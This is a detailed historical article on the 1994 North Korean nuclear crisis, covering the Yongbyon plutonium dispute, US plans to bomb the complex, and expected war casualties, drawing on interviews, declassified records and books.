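# The 1994 North Korean nuclear crisis and the choice of the Agreed Framework over a preventive strike

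## The Yongbyon reactor and the inspection dispute, 1985 to May 1994

The 1994 North Korean nuclear crisis was a confrontation between the United States and North Korea over plutonium, a metal used in nuclear bombs. At Yongbyon, a complex about 100 kilometers north of the capital, Pyongyang, North Korea ran a reactor that produced plutonium and was finishing a plant that could extract it. In 1994 the US Defense Department prepared a plan to bomb the complex, but President Bill Clinton never ordered the attack. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea halted its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors of a different kind. The agreement broke down in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

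After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, the United States had no military equal. Ten months earlier, an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The Soviet collapse also left North Korea without its main protector, and Moscow and Beijing both opened relations with South Korea. According to *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite*, the opening chapter of a Brookings history of the crisis (2004), the North Korean economy was shrinking by 10 to 15 percent a year in the early 1990s, and by 1992 the South's output was more than ten times the North's.

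An attack on Yongbyon would have been a preventive strike, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a new capability. A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. Writers on Korea often use "pre-emptive" for both, but a government that pre-empts expects a war whatever it does and wants to strike first, while one considering prevention has to weigh a war now against a later danger it can only estimate. International lawyers also find it much easier to defend a strike against an imminent attack than one against a future arsenal.

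### How the reactor made plutonium

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. When a uranium-235 atom splits inside a reactor, it releases neutrons. Some of these split more uranium-235 and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and turns within days into plutonium-239, which can be used to make bombs.

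Most reactors contain a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. Ordinary water works as a moderator but absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel must first be enriched, a difficult industrial process that is also a separate route to a bomb. Graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so a graphite reactor can run on natural uranium. North Korea had deposits of both uranium and graphite, and the head of its nuclear program told Robert Alvarez, a US official who inspected Yongbyon in November 1994, that the country chose this type of reactor to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. He also said the design had been available in open publications since the late 1950s (Alvarez 2003). It closely resembled Calder Hall, a British station that opened in 1956 to produce military plutonium as well as electricity.

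The Yongbyon reactor started up in 1986. It is usually described as a 5-megawatt reactor, but that figure is its electrical output. Plutonium production depends on heat output, which Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, put at 25 megawatts. A reactor like this typically makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day, so a year of uninterrupted operation would produce about 8 kilograms. The reactor did not run that smoothly, and Hecker, Lee and Braun, in *North Korea's Choice*, put its capacity at roughly 6 kilograms a year, about enough for one bomb.

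By 1994 the reactor held about 8,000 fuel rods containing some 48 tons of uranium. The Nautilus Institute estimates that the rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. Alvarez and other officials thought this was possibly enough for five or six weapons, which assumes about 5 kilograms each. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a retrospective by a former CIA analyst, gives four or five. The difference between the two estimates means little, because nobody outside North Korea knew how much plutonium its designers would need for a working weapon.

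The plutonium in the rods cannot be used in a bomb until it is chemically separated from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. Workers behind thick concrete chop up the rods, dissolve them in nitric acid, and wash the solution with a mixture of tributyl phosphate and kerosene, which draws out the uranium and plutonium. Most of what remains is highly radioactive liquid. At Yongbyon, North Korea did this work in a six-story building nearly as long as two football fields, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Its engineers had copied a Belgian plant whose owners had published the details. Alvarez puts the building's intended capacity at about 160 tons of fuel a year, enough to reprocess the whole 1994 load in under four months. But the plant was still in early trials, and he thought several months to a year was more realistic.

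The reprocessing plant did not prove that North Korea wanted bombs. The fuel rods had a magnesium-alloy cladding that corrodes in water, so the operators could not store them in a pond indefinitely, and Froscher accepts that they had to reprocess the fuel eventually. A series of high-explosive tests at Yongbyon pointed more clearly to weapons, because engineers need such tests to learn how to compress a plutonium sphere evenly.

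Two larger reactors of the same family were under construction, one of 50 megawatts at Yongbyon and one of 200 megawatts at Taechon. Mansourov (1995), a former Soviet diplomat in Pyongyang, gives planned completion dates of 1995 to 1996 for the smaller and 1997 to 1998 for the larger. If plutonium output rises in step with power, the two would have made about fifty times as much as the existing reactor, or some 300 kilograms a year. This estimate is crude and assumes the reactors would run well, which North Korea had not yet managed anywhere. Even a fraction of that output would have taken the country from a handful of bombs to dozens by the end of the decade.

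### Six years without inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all its members except five recognized nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. Each non-nuclear member must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check the declaration, a system known as safeguards. The treaty allows reprocessing as long as inspectors can watch it. The dispute over Yongbyon was therefore about whether North Korea had told the truth about how much plutonium it had already separated.

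North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. The United States had pressed the Soviet Union to demand this, and Moscow offered North Korea four power reactors in return but never delivered them. Members have eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency sent the wrong form, and its staff found out only when the eighteen months were nearly over. North Korea received another eighteen months, which ran out in December 1988 without a signed agreement. American officials were focused on the crumbling Soviet bloc, and CIA analysts were still writing in March 1989 that the Yongbyon reactor might serve a civilian power program.

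North Korea's own conditions were that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and end Team Spirit, a yearly US–South Korean exercise that could involve hundreds of thousands of troops. North Korea regarded the exercise as a rehearsal for invasion. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, and that December South Korea's president declared that his country had none. The two Koreas soon signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, reprocessing and enrichment. Washington and Seoul canceled Team Spirit for 1992. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement that January, and it took effect on 10 April 1992.

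By 1992 the Yongbyon reactor had been running for six years without international inspection, which led to the later dispute over its plutonium production.

### The declaration and the samples

North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. The report listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant and, to the agency's surprise, disclosed that the plant had already separated a small quantity of plutonium. Accounts put the amount at 80 to 100 grams, far too little for a bomb. North Korea said the plutonium came from a batch of damaged reactor fuel rods, reprocessed in a single run in 1990. The foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, told a visiting American delegation that the agency could see "anything it likes," the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

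Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and by July they had found that the two did not match. The proportions of plutonium's isotopes depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single reprocessing run must have matching proportions. Inspectors can also date the separation by measuring the americium-241 in the plutonium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 steadily decays.

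The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and that the plutonium and the waste did not match each other. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said the two were "like two gloves which don't match." Some of the waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared, some of the declared plutonium implied waste that inspectors had not seen, and the analysis suggested several reprocessing runs. Blix cautioned that the samples did not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the kilograms needed for a bomb.

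North Korea's explanation, in a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated, was that solution from a basic extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank. It said it had told Blix so in May 1992. Mixed waste might explain why the waste did not match the plutonium, but it would not explain why the plutonium did not match the fuel it supposedly came from.

Reprocessing waste could settle the matter because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix put its volume at about 200 cubic meters per kilogram of plutonium separated, while a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist. In late 1992 the United States gave the agency satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One was a building that agency officials had visited that September and taken for a single-story military store. Photographs taken during its construction showed a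 lower floor that landscaping had since buried. Workers had covered the other site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

### Special inspections and the withdrawal notice

Blix first asked for an informal visit, then on 9 February 1993 demanded a "special inspection," a right the agency had never before used against an undeclared site. He had in mind the agency's recent humiliation in Iraq, where inspectors learned after the Gulf War that the government had run a secret weapons program alongside the facilities they were checking. North Korea answered that the two places were military and objected to the agency's use of a third party's intelligence. The second objection carried some political weight because the third party was the United States, North Korea's main enemy. But the agency's doubts had begun with its own samples, months before it had the satellite pictures.

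On 22 February Blix showed the photographs to the IAEA's board in closed session, and three days later the board called for access within a month. The allies, who had canceled Team Spirit in 1992, were going ahead with it that March. Donald Gregg, then US ambassador in Seoul, later called the decision to revive it "one of the biggest mistakes" of American policy toward Korea. North Korea declared a "state of semi-war." State Department officials told the new secretary of state, Warren Christopher, in a memorandum that there was "very little reason for serious concern."

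On 12 March 1993, seven weeks into Clinton's presidency, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which no member had done before. The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it judges its supreme interests to be in danger, so the withdrawal would take effect on 12 June. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council urged North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

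American diplomats led by Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, met North Korean diplomats in New York from 2 to 11 June. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before it was due to take effect, and the United States gave an assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons. North Korea thus won the direct talks with Washington that it had sought for years, without making any irreversible concession. It then claimed a "unique" status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. In a letter that the United Nations (1994) circulated, it argued that this status allowed inspectors to check only that nobody had diverted material since February 1993, which kept them from investigating what had happened before.

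Even the narrower check began to fail. Inspectors did no work in the country between September 1993 and a partial inspection in March 1994. By November 1993, the agency's surveillance equipment was running out of power and film, according to a State Department memorandum summarized in *North Korea and the United States* (Wampler, 2005). In December, the IAEA reported that safeguards had deteriorated further.

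### What US intelligence believed

American suspicion centered on a 1989 shutdown of the reactor. North Korea acknowledged the shutdown but said its workers had removed only damaged fuel rods. According to the *NRDC Nuclear Notebook*, a series by an American environmental group, the US intelligence community believed that the operators had secretly removed fuel during a 70-day halt and later separated the plutonium. The State Department put the amount at 6 to 8 kilograms, about what the reactor could make in a good year.

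In November 1993 the intelligence agencies produced a formal joint estimate, which reportedly gave a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already made one or two nuclear weapons. The phrase soon reached the newspapers, and it sounded firmer than the evidence was. The samples were strong evidence that some undeclared plutonium existed. The agencies inferred from the reactor shutdown and the concealment at the waste sites that it amounted to kilograms. They were guessing when they judged that North Korean engineers, whom no American had met, had built a weapon from it.

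U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed about whether North Korea had a bomb, with the State Department's intelligence bureau dissenting. James Woolsey, the CIA director, had said earlier that year that North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb but had not yet built one, while Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, told Congress that it had at least one. General James Clapper, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, one of the most hawkish agencies on North Korea, later admitted that he had doubted the bomb existed. "We didn't have smoking gun evidence either way," he said, explaining that his analysts had therefore assumed the worst case. Froscher suspects that the failure to detect Iraq's program had made analysts unwilling to underestimate another one. According to Mansourov, Russian intelligence officers believed that North Korea had dropped the military side of the program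 by May 1992 and was hiding what it had done earlier.

Alvarez's team later found one piece of evidence in North Korea's favor, about 700 damaged fuel rods in a dry pit near the reactor. The team concluded that the reactor had had to stop in its early years for reasons other than refueling. This made the official account of broken fuel at least plausible, but North Korea could also have removed intact rods.

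### The unloading of the reactor

The reactor core was the best remaining evidence of whether the operators had replaced the fuel in 1989, as Robert Gates, Woolsey's predecessor at the CIA, had pointed out when he left office. If the core still held its original load from 1986, the fuel should show about eight years of use by 1994. If the operators had replaced it in 1989, it should show about five. Because rods in the middle of a core burn faster than rods at the edge, inspectors could interpret a measurement only if they knew where the rod had sat. The IAEA wanted to choose a sample of rods as they came out, record their positions and set them aside.

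In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the whole core without allowing this (Froscher puts the start in April). A crane lifted the rods from their channels, and operators pushed them through a tunnel into baskets in a storage pool. In a memorandum of about 18 May, Gallucci told Christopher that matters had not quite reached the point of no return, but that the United States had to act soon to keep any ability to account for the fuel. The unloading went faster than the diplomacy, and in early June Blix told the Security Council that the agency could no longer reconstruct the reactor's past from the core.

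That ended the best chance of learning whether North Korea already had a bomb's worth of plutonium. The rods were now cooling in a pool at Yongbyon, on the same site as the reprocessing plant.

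## The plan to bomb Yongbyon

American officials had raised the idea of attacking Yongbyon more than two years before North Korea unloaded the reactor. In December 1991 the Pentagon let it be known that it was drawing up contingency plans for a strike, a step that a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Pyongyang Has to Take the Warning Seriously*, called unusual. In private, however, George H. W. Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney, had told South Korean and Japanese leaders that they should not consider "military measures," because discussing them could jeopardize "our initial diplomatic strategy," according to a State Department paper in a briefing book for a meeting on 17 December 1991, published in *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017).

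Cheney's reason was diplomatic. In this record, at least, he did not argue that bombing would fail or start a war, and the word "initial" left room to return to the question. Wampler's conclusion that the administration ruled out force goes slightly further than Cheney's words. The timing also explains much of his position. The two Koreas were about to renounce reprocessing and enrichment, and a public threat would have given Pyongyang an excuse to back out. South Korea's government was also still angry that Washington had consulted it so little about withdrawing American nuclear weapons.

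Bush's officials did not expect North Korea to bargain honestly. The State Department paper acknowledged that Pyongyang might have no intention of changing course, and a memorandum from early 1992 called nuclear weapons in North Korean hands "intolerable." But the officials looked to sanctions for pressure, and one Pentagon paper called these "nooses" to tighten if North Korea stalled. They also admitted to gaps in their intelligence about reprocessing at Yongbyon, which would have hampered an air attack as well, and saw signs that North Korea might move and hide equipment before inspectors arrived.

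### What Perry ordered

William Perry became defense secretary in February 1994. At the end of March he said on television that there was no danger of a military confrontation in the near future, but by 19 May newspapers were quoting him on a near-term crisis. That spring he ordered his staff to plan an air strike on Yongbyon with conventional precision weapons.

The fullest account of the plan comes from Ashton Carter, a physicist who was then an assistant secretary of defense (no relation to the former president). He described it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Three Crises with North Korea* (Carter, 2003), and a month later in a Frontline interview, *Ashton Carter* (2003). His planners studied the complex building by building and determined where a precision weapon would have to land to destroy each one. They concentrated on the reactor, but the target list also included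 the plant that made its fuel, the reprocessing plant, and the reactors still under construction. Carter said tactical aircraft, long-range bombers or cruise missiles could have carried out the strike, alone or together.

Perry also spoke of bombers or missiles in Frontline's *William Perry* (2003), and thought either would have worked. Many later accounts name the F-117, the stealth attack plane that had bombed Baghdad in 1991. *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (Los Angeles Times), a 2017 interview, names it only in the newspaper's introduction. The F-117 is plausible because it was designed for this sort of target, but neither Perry nor Carter named an aircraft in these interviews.

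The unfinished reactors mattered as much as the working one, because most of North Korea's future plutonium would have come from them. They had never run and held no radioactive fuel, so bombing them would not have risked contamination.

Carter told the senators that his staff was "very confident" of three results:

- The strike would destroy the reactor.
- It would entomb the plutonium.
- It could do both while the reactor was running, without sending a radioactive plume downwind as at Chernobyl, the Soviet power station where a reactor exploded in 1986.

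Overall, he said, the strike would set the program back many years.

The plume was a serious worry because the Yongbyon reactor, like Chernobyl's, used graphite as its moderator. Graphite can burn, and a fire in the core would carry radioactive material into the air. At Chernobyl the graphite burned for days. The Yongbyon reactor produced 25 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,200 at Chernobyl, so even a bad fire would have released much less. Carter did not tell the committee how the planners meant to prevent a fire. Entombing the plutonium presumably meant collapsing the concrete structure onto the fuel, so that North Korea would have had to dig through highly radioactive rubble to recover it.

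John Cushman, a retired American general who had commanded the defense of the western half of the border in the 1970s, was less sure. On 23 May 1994 he laid out the case for a strike in *Military Options in Korea's End Game* (Cushman, 1994), but warned that it "could well produce catastrophic radioactive pollution over a wide area" and advised attacking while the reactor was shut down. He also pointed out that North Korean commandos could retaliate by attacking South Korea's nuclear power stations. Cushman admitted that he was not well informed about the technical side, and Carter's staff had studied the buildings, so Carter's judgment deserves more weight, though no outsider has been able to check it.

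Nearly everything Perry and Carter have said in public about the plan dates from 2002 or later. By then the Agreed Framework was collapsing, and both men were urging President George W. Bush to negotiate while keeping a threat of force in reserve. Their argument depended on a strike that would have worked and a war terrible enough to be worth avoiding, and they describe both in their accounts. Their recollections agree with each other and with the few written records that survive from 1994, but the two men were close colleagues and wrote several of these accounts together.

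### What bombing could not reach

The strike could not destroy plutonium that North Korea had already separated, and Carter told the senators that nobody outside the country knew where it was. Cushman openly accepted this limit. His version of the strike was meant to hold North Korea to the one or two weapons it might already have, which he thought the United States could cope with. He left the workshops where engineers might be assembling weapons off his target list because he assumed they were underground.

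The planners could also target only the sites they knew about. In 2003 Ashton Carter listed undetected sites that might have existed elsewhere, including a weapons-design laboratory and a uranium enrichment plant. American analysts had not identified any such sites in 1994.

In a thesis finished in May 1993, *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?*, US Air Force major Steven Prebeck estimated what a preventive attack could destroy (Prebeck, 1993). The thesis was an academic exercise, not a draft of Perry's plan. Prebeck assumed that North Korea had ten finished weapons. He expected a single surprise strike by 26 F-117s and about 50 cruise missiles to destroy seven of them and about a quarter of the manufacturing capacity. A long campaign on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War, he thought, would destroy three-quarters of the manufacturing capacity but only three or four weapons, because North Korea would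 have had weeks to scatter them. He concluded that a preventive attack was "not militarily possible."

Prebeck's estimates look much worse than Carter's, mainly because he set a harder test. He counted the attack as a failure if a single weapon survived, while Perry wanted to stop North Korea from making more plutonium. Prebeck also based his expected damage on Iraq, where inspectors were still finding nuclear equipment after a campaign of almost 2,500 sorties against nuclear, biological and chemical targets. Iraq had spread its program over five main centers, whereas North Korea's known plutonium plants were mostly in one complex. North Korea's air defenses, though large, faced mainly south. An attack could quite possibly have destroyed Yongbyon and still left North Korea with a bomb or two.

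A strike also could not remove what North Korean engineers had learned by building a reactor that did not depend on foreign suppliers. An anonymous reviewer whose comments Cushman printed argued that bombing Yongbyon "would only buy time," and that North Korea would hide its next program better. Iraq had done much the same after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. The reviewer added that Washington should decide beforehand how to use the time. Carter does not address this question in his later accounts of the plan.

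### Where the fuel rods were

A strike was worth most while the plutonium was in one known place, and North Korea could change that place within months.

The 8,000 fuel rods were inside the reactor until May 1994, so a single attack could have destroyed the reactor and buried most of the plutonium it had made. Carter's claims about entombing the plutonium and bombing a running reactor fit this period best.

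The unloading of the reactor's fuel rods changed that. In his 2003 interview Carter described North Korea as still "preparing to remove some fuel rods" in June 1994, but he misremembered the order of events. Perry treated the unloading as already done in his statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 17 June 1994, which is among the papers that the Department of Defense (1994) later declassified. By then, bombing the reactor would have stopped it from producing more plutonium but would not have eliminated the five or six bombs' worth already in the storage pool.

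The pool was a worse target because the rods were freshly out of the core and intensely radioactive, and a bomb might have scattered them as easily as buried them. Carter did not distinguish in his testimony between entombing plutonium in a reactor and entombing it in a pool. The reprocessing plant was the more obvious target. Without it, North Korea would have had to build or improvise another while the rods corroded in the pool.

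A strike would have had to come before the reprocessing plant separated plutonium from the fuel rods. In *The Crisis Last Time* (The New York Times, 2003), Perry and Carter wrote that North Korea could move separated plutonium anywhere, which would make it much harder to find and destroy. They wrote this as the danger was returning. Weeks later, Carter told the Senate that North Korea was reportedly trucking the rods away from Yongbyon, beyond the reach of inspectors and bombs.

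In June 1994, Washington had until North Korea began reprocessing to act. Perry and Carter later estimated that reprocessing would have yielded the plutonium within a few months. The wait gave diplomacy a chance, but it also gave North Korea time to prepare. Prebeck had described this problem a year earlier. To win support abroad, the United States would have to negotiate openly for weeks, and it would lose the element of surprise. Surprise mattered less for a strike on the reactor or the six-story reprocessing plant, which North Korea could not move, than for one on fuel rods or finished plutonium, which it could.

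To prepare for North Korea's response, Cushman insisted that before attacking, the United States reinforce its troops in South Korea and obtain a vote in Congress that plainly covered such an attack. He wrote that a surprise attack without public debate "would not be the American way." Both steps would also have warned Pyongyang of the attack.

### The public case for a strike

The best-known call for a strike came from Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter, who had been national security adviser and under secretary of state under George H. W. Bush. In the Washington Post of 15 June 1994, they proposed giving North Korea an ultimatum. It must let the IAEA monitor its fuel continuously, to prove that it was not reprocessing, or the United States would destroy its ability to do so.

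Their proposal was narrower than the plan prepared for Perry. It called for force only if North Korea reprocessed the rods, and only against the one plant where it could do so on a significant scale. North Korea could therefore avoid an attack without giving up anything it already had. But the proposal did nothing about the plutonium already separated, and it depended on North Korea believing that the Americans would attack.

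The government responded mainly through its policy. Press guidance that the White House circulated on 14 June, the day before the article appeared, described a "phased, step-by-step approach" through United Nations sanctions. The accompanying message for officials was that the United States would not provoke an attack but must not invite one by seeming weak or unready. The White House was still open to hearing Kanter's views, though. Department of Defense papers list him among the outside experts due there on 20 June, along with Selig Harrison, the leading advocate of offering North Korea recognition and aid in exchange for giving up its nuclear program.

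That July, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1994) accepted Scowcroft and Kanter's premise. It argued that once North Korea began reprocessing, only air strikes on the plant could deny it more weapons, but that Clinton would not order them because he had not reinforced South Korea enough to protect Seoul from artillery.

Perry and Carter disagreed on the most important question, how North Korea would respond to a strike. Perry thought it "quite likely" that a strike would set off a conventional war, and by 2017 he was predicting a military response "with high confidence." Carter proposed warning North Korea in advance that attacking the South would end its regime, leaving Pyongyang to decide whether to escalate. He told Frontline that nobody could promise the president that this would work, and that the war would have killed many tens of thousands of people, but he thought the danger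 of a nuclear North Korea justified the risk. Both men expected the United States to win such a war, but Carter had more confidence in deterrence and was more afraid of North Korea having the bomb.

### How close it came to an order

Perry told Frontline that the administration "seriously considered" striking the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and that he had looked at a plan for it. "We did not ever reject it," he said. "We just set it off to the side." He said the government would try everything else first, and that he and his colleagues had been willing to risk a war but not to start one. He said he recommended that Clinton send more troops to South Korea before the Security Council voted on sanctions, because North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

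Popular accounts are more dramatic. *History lesson* (Washington Examiner, 2025) describes a White House briefing on 16 June 1994 about military options for stopping a North Korean bomb, and its headline says Clinton "blinked." The Cato Institute's *Laying South Korea's Kim Young Sam to Rest* reports that the American government had decided to strike. Relying on Kim's own memoir, it credits the South Korean president with talking Clinton out of it.

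The evidence from 1994 supports Perry's account. The Daily Beast's *The Last Korean Meltdown* says he reviewed the strike plan with his commanders on 14 June. It describes the White House briefing two days later as being about the defense of South Korea, and Perry says the same. He was presenting three options for reinforcement when Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Department of Defense papers are consistent with this account. Agendas for the cabinet-level meetings of 20 and 27 May list talks and sanctions. On 14 June, the day of the strike plan review, cabinet-level officials met to settle the text of a sanctions resolution. The papers prepared for Perry's White House meeting on 16 June had attachments on military readiness, the sanctions draft and North Korea's withdrawal from the IAEA.

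These papers are weak evidence on their own. The department released them with much of the text blacked out, including most of a memorandum about an options paper for a meeting on 10 June. Officials planning a surprise attack also would not put it on a widely circulated agenda. But the papers make it hard to believe that Clinton had a strike order in front of him on 16 June, and no participant has described one.

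Perry and Carter were also willing to recommend a strike when they favored one. In 2006, as North Korea prepared to test a long-range missile, they publicly urged the United States to destroy it on its launch pad, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The comparison is imperfect because both were out of office by 2006 and freer to speak, but Perry has never claimed to have given Clinton similar advice in 1994.

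The popular version probably arose because the strike plan, the troop reinforcements, the sanctions resolution and Jimmy Carter's visit all coincided within a few days, when the people involved expected a war. *The Peacemaker* quotes Howell Estes, the senior US Air Force officer in Korea, as saying that "inside we all thought we were going to war." According to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, Perry and Ashton Carter said they had spent much of the first half of 1994 preparing for one. They had plans to strike the nuclear sites and to mobilize hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably follow. But war could also have started without an American strike, because North Korea might have attacked in response to sanctions or to reinforcements that it took for the start of an invasion.

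Washington would have come much closer to ordering a strike if North Korea had started to reprocess the fuel rods. Sanctions would have been too slow by then, and Perry said the administration had resolved to take every action to stop the program, even at the risk of war. North Korea left the rods in the cooling pool that summer, so Clinton never had to decide whether to strike.

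## The war Washington expected and South Korea's refusal

A strike could have started a war in June 1994, and Clinton's officials thought that a sanctions vote at the United Nations or a shipload of American reinforcements might also start one.

### Why officials expected a war

Seoul had about ten million people in 1994, and its center is only 40 to 50 kilometers from the border. In the Frontline documentary *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, Ashton Carter discussed what would have followed a strike on Yongbyon. He described a million North Korean soldiers at the border, thousands of guns trained on Seoul, and Scud missiles aimed at the rest of the South. He said the bombing could have been surgical "within its own frame," but its larger consequences would not have been.

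Most of those guns could not reach the middle of the city. The ones that could were mainly 170-millimeter guns and 240-millimeter rocket launchers, and estimates put several hundred of them near the border. Many sat in tunnels dug into hillsides, so silencing them would have taken days. The shorter-range guns could still hit the northern suburbs and the troops defending them.

The planned strike would have left all of these weapons intact, a problem American officials had faced before. In April 1969 North Korea shot down a US Navy reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and President Nixon did not retaliate. *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat* (Wampler 2019) includes the record of a later meeting at which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, drew the lesson that "the trick in any action taken would be to preclude a counter blow." He expected that next time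 Nixon would either do nothing or pick something close to the most extreme option. In his view, a raid by three planes carried much the same risk of retaliation as a raid by 25, and only a heavy blow might prevent it. By that reasoning, the Yongbyon strike was large enough to provoke North Korea but far too small to disarm it.

On 19 March 1994 Park Yong-su, North Korea's negotiator in talks with the South at the border village of Panmunjom, told his counterpart that Seoul was not far away and would "turn into a sea of flames" (usually translated as "sea of fire") if war came. A closed-circuit camera recorded him, and South Koreans soon saw the tape on television. Smith's film plays the clip as part of the June crisis, which makes it look like a response to sanctions, but Park spoke about three months earlier. His threat was also conditional, since he first said that North Korea would go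 to war if the other side forced it to.

By early June, North Korea was declaring that it would treat United Nations sanctions as an act of war. Perry said the language "got our attention," which he assumed was its purpose. Gallucci, who was running the negotiations, told Smith that he and his colleagues all thought a sanctions resolution alone might well lead to a North Korean military response. Clinton had been uneasy about this for months. He told South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, by telephone on 7 December 1993 that if inspections did not resume soon, Washington would be back in the Security Council on sanctions, "with all the dangers that entails" (Clinton Presidential Library 2026).

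The case for discounting the threats was serious. Ashton Carter himself thought that North Korea's leaders cared most about their own survival, and their generals must have known that they would lose a full war. North Korea could have answered a strike, or even more easily a trade embargo, with a night of shelling, a commando raid or nothing at all. Sanctions would have hurt slowly, so a government that wanted to survive had little reason to start a losing war over them in the first week.

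American officials still worried, because they could not tell what North Korea's leaders would believe. Leaders who cared only about survival would hold their fire if they thought no further attack would follow a strike, but would have strong reason to shoot first if they thought the strike would begin an invasion. American officials therefore feared that a preventive strike, or even preparations for one, would cause a North Korean pre-emptive strike. Perry later told North Korean officials that his greatest fear had been a war that began through miscalculation by one or both sides, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research group in Washington that collects declassified records.

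### What the casualty figures measured

The figures that appear in nearly every account come from *The Two Koreas*, a 1997 book by Don Oberdorfer, a former Washington Post correspondent. He wrote that the Pentagon expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops to be killed or wounded in the first 90 days of a war. He dated the estimate to a briefing that Clinton received on 19 May 1994, and put the cost to the United States at more than $61 billion. The troop figures exclude North Korean losses and civilian deaths, which the book describes only as enormous.

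Oberdorfer also reported a higher estimate, which he credited to General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea. According to *The Two Koreas*, the Los Angeles Times review of his book, a war could have killed a million people, including more than 100,000 American soldiers, and cost over $100 billion, about double the cost of the Gulf War. Oberdorfer put the wider damage, in destroyed property and lost business across the region, at a trillion dollars.

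Luck's figures and the Pentagon's are compatible, because one set covers three months and includes the wounded, while the other covers a whole war and counts only the dead. Later accounts have mixed them together. Charles Kartman, a State Department official who worked on Korea, told Smith that the estimates went "up to 100,000 American casualties," which would mean most were wounded rather than killed. He also agreed that civilian deaths would have reached the hundreds of thousands.

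All of these numbers are estimates for a full war, not forecasts of what would have followed a strike on Yongbyon. The United States kept about 37,000 troops in South Korea in 1994, so it could have lost 52,000 only after sending many more. South Korea's loss of 490,000 would have equaled three-quarters of its roughly 650,000 active troops, although it could also have called up millions of reservists.

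Washington expected the war the allies had rehearsed for years under Operations Plan 5027, their plan for defending the South. American and South Korean troops would try to stop a North Korean invasion short of Seoul while reinforcements crossed the Pacific, and would then counterattack into the North. Perry told Smith that officials had gone over the contingency plans carefully and concluded that they would "undoubtedly" defeat an invasion, but that the number of casualties would depend very much on how well prepared they were. He had already told the next South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, in 1998 that the allies could undoubtedly have won, with many casualties, according to *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017), an Associated Press report.

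Ashton Carter told a Harvard panel in 2003 that he and his colleagues had been sure they could destroy the North Korean regime in three to four weeks, The Harvard Crimson reported. But he added that it would have been "no Desert Storm," because the fighting would have been in the suburbs of Seoul and the civilian death toll would have "shock[ed] the conscience of the world." A victory in under a month is hard to reconcile with half a million military casualties over three months. Either the planners expected heavy fighting to continue after the regime fell, or the two statements rest on different assumptions about the war.

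The exact numbers deserve little weight. Pennington's article appeared alongside newly declassified documents, but he took the figure of 52,000 from Oberdorfer's book. The best-known estimate of the war therefore rests on what officials told a journalist after the crisis, when several of them were defending the Agreed Framework against critics who called it appeasement. The prospect of a terrible war made the agreement look better. Military casualty estimates made before a war also tend to be too high. The Pentagon had prepared for thousands of American dead in the Gulf in 1991, but about 150 died in combat.

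But Korea differed from the Gulf in ways that made the estimates more believable. Kuwait's desert gave the coalition room to bomb for weeks before its troops met the Iraqis at close range, while the North Korean army was already within reach of Seoul. The most quoted figures also leave out the city's civilians, the people most likely to die. It is reasonable to accept that in May and June 1994 officials expected a war with tens of thousands of American casualties and far more Korean ones. It is much less clear that a strike would have led to that war, and no 1994 estimate of that probability has come to light.

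### Sanctions without provoking an attack

On his first trip to Seoul as defense secretary, in April 1994, Perry told the South Korean defense minister, Rhee Byong-tae, that the United States would not initiate or provoke a war but should not invite one by being weak. A heavily redacted cable of 21 April, published by the National Security Archive, records the conversation. Perry saw no imminent danger of war. He wanted to keep negotiating and to impose sanctions if talks failed. Meanwhile, he wanted to strengthen the allied forces whether or not North Korea called that provocative.

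White House press guidance repeated the formula almost unchanged in mid-June, but by then its parts had begun to conflict. In April, the reinforcements had been modest steps that North Korea could denounce without feeling cornered. By June the United States was seeking sanctions, and Perry wanted more troops in place before any vote. But a rush of troops just as the Council voted would have looked to North Korea like the start of an invasion.

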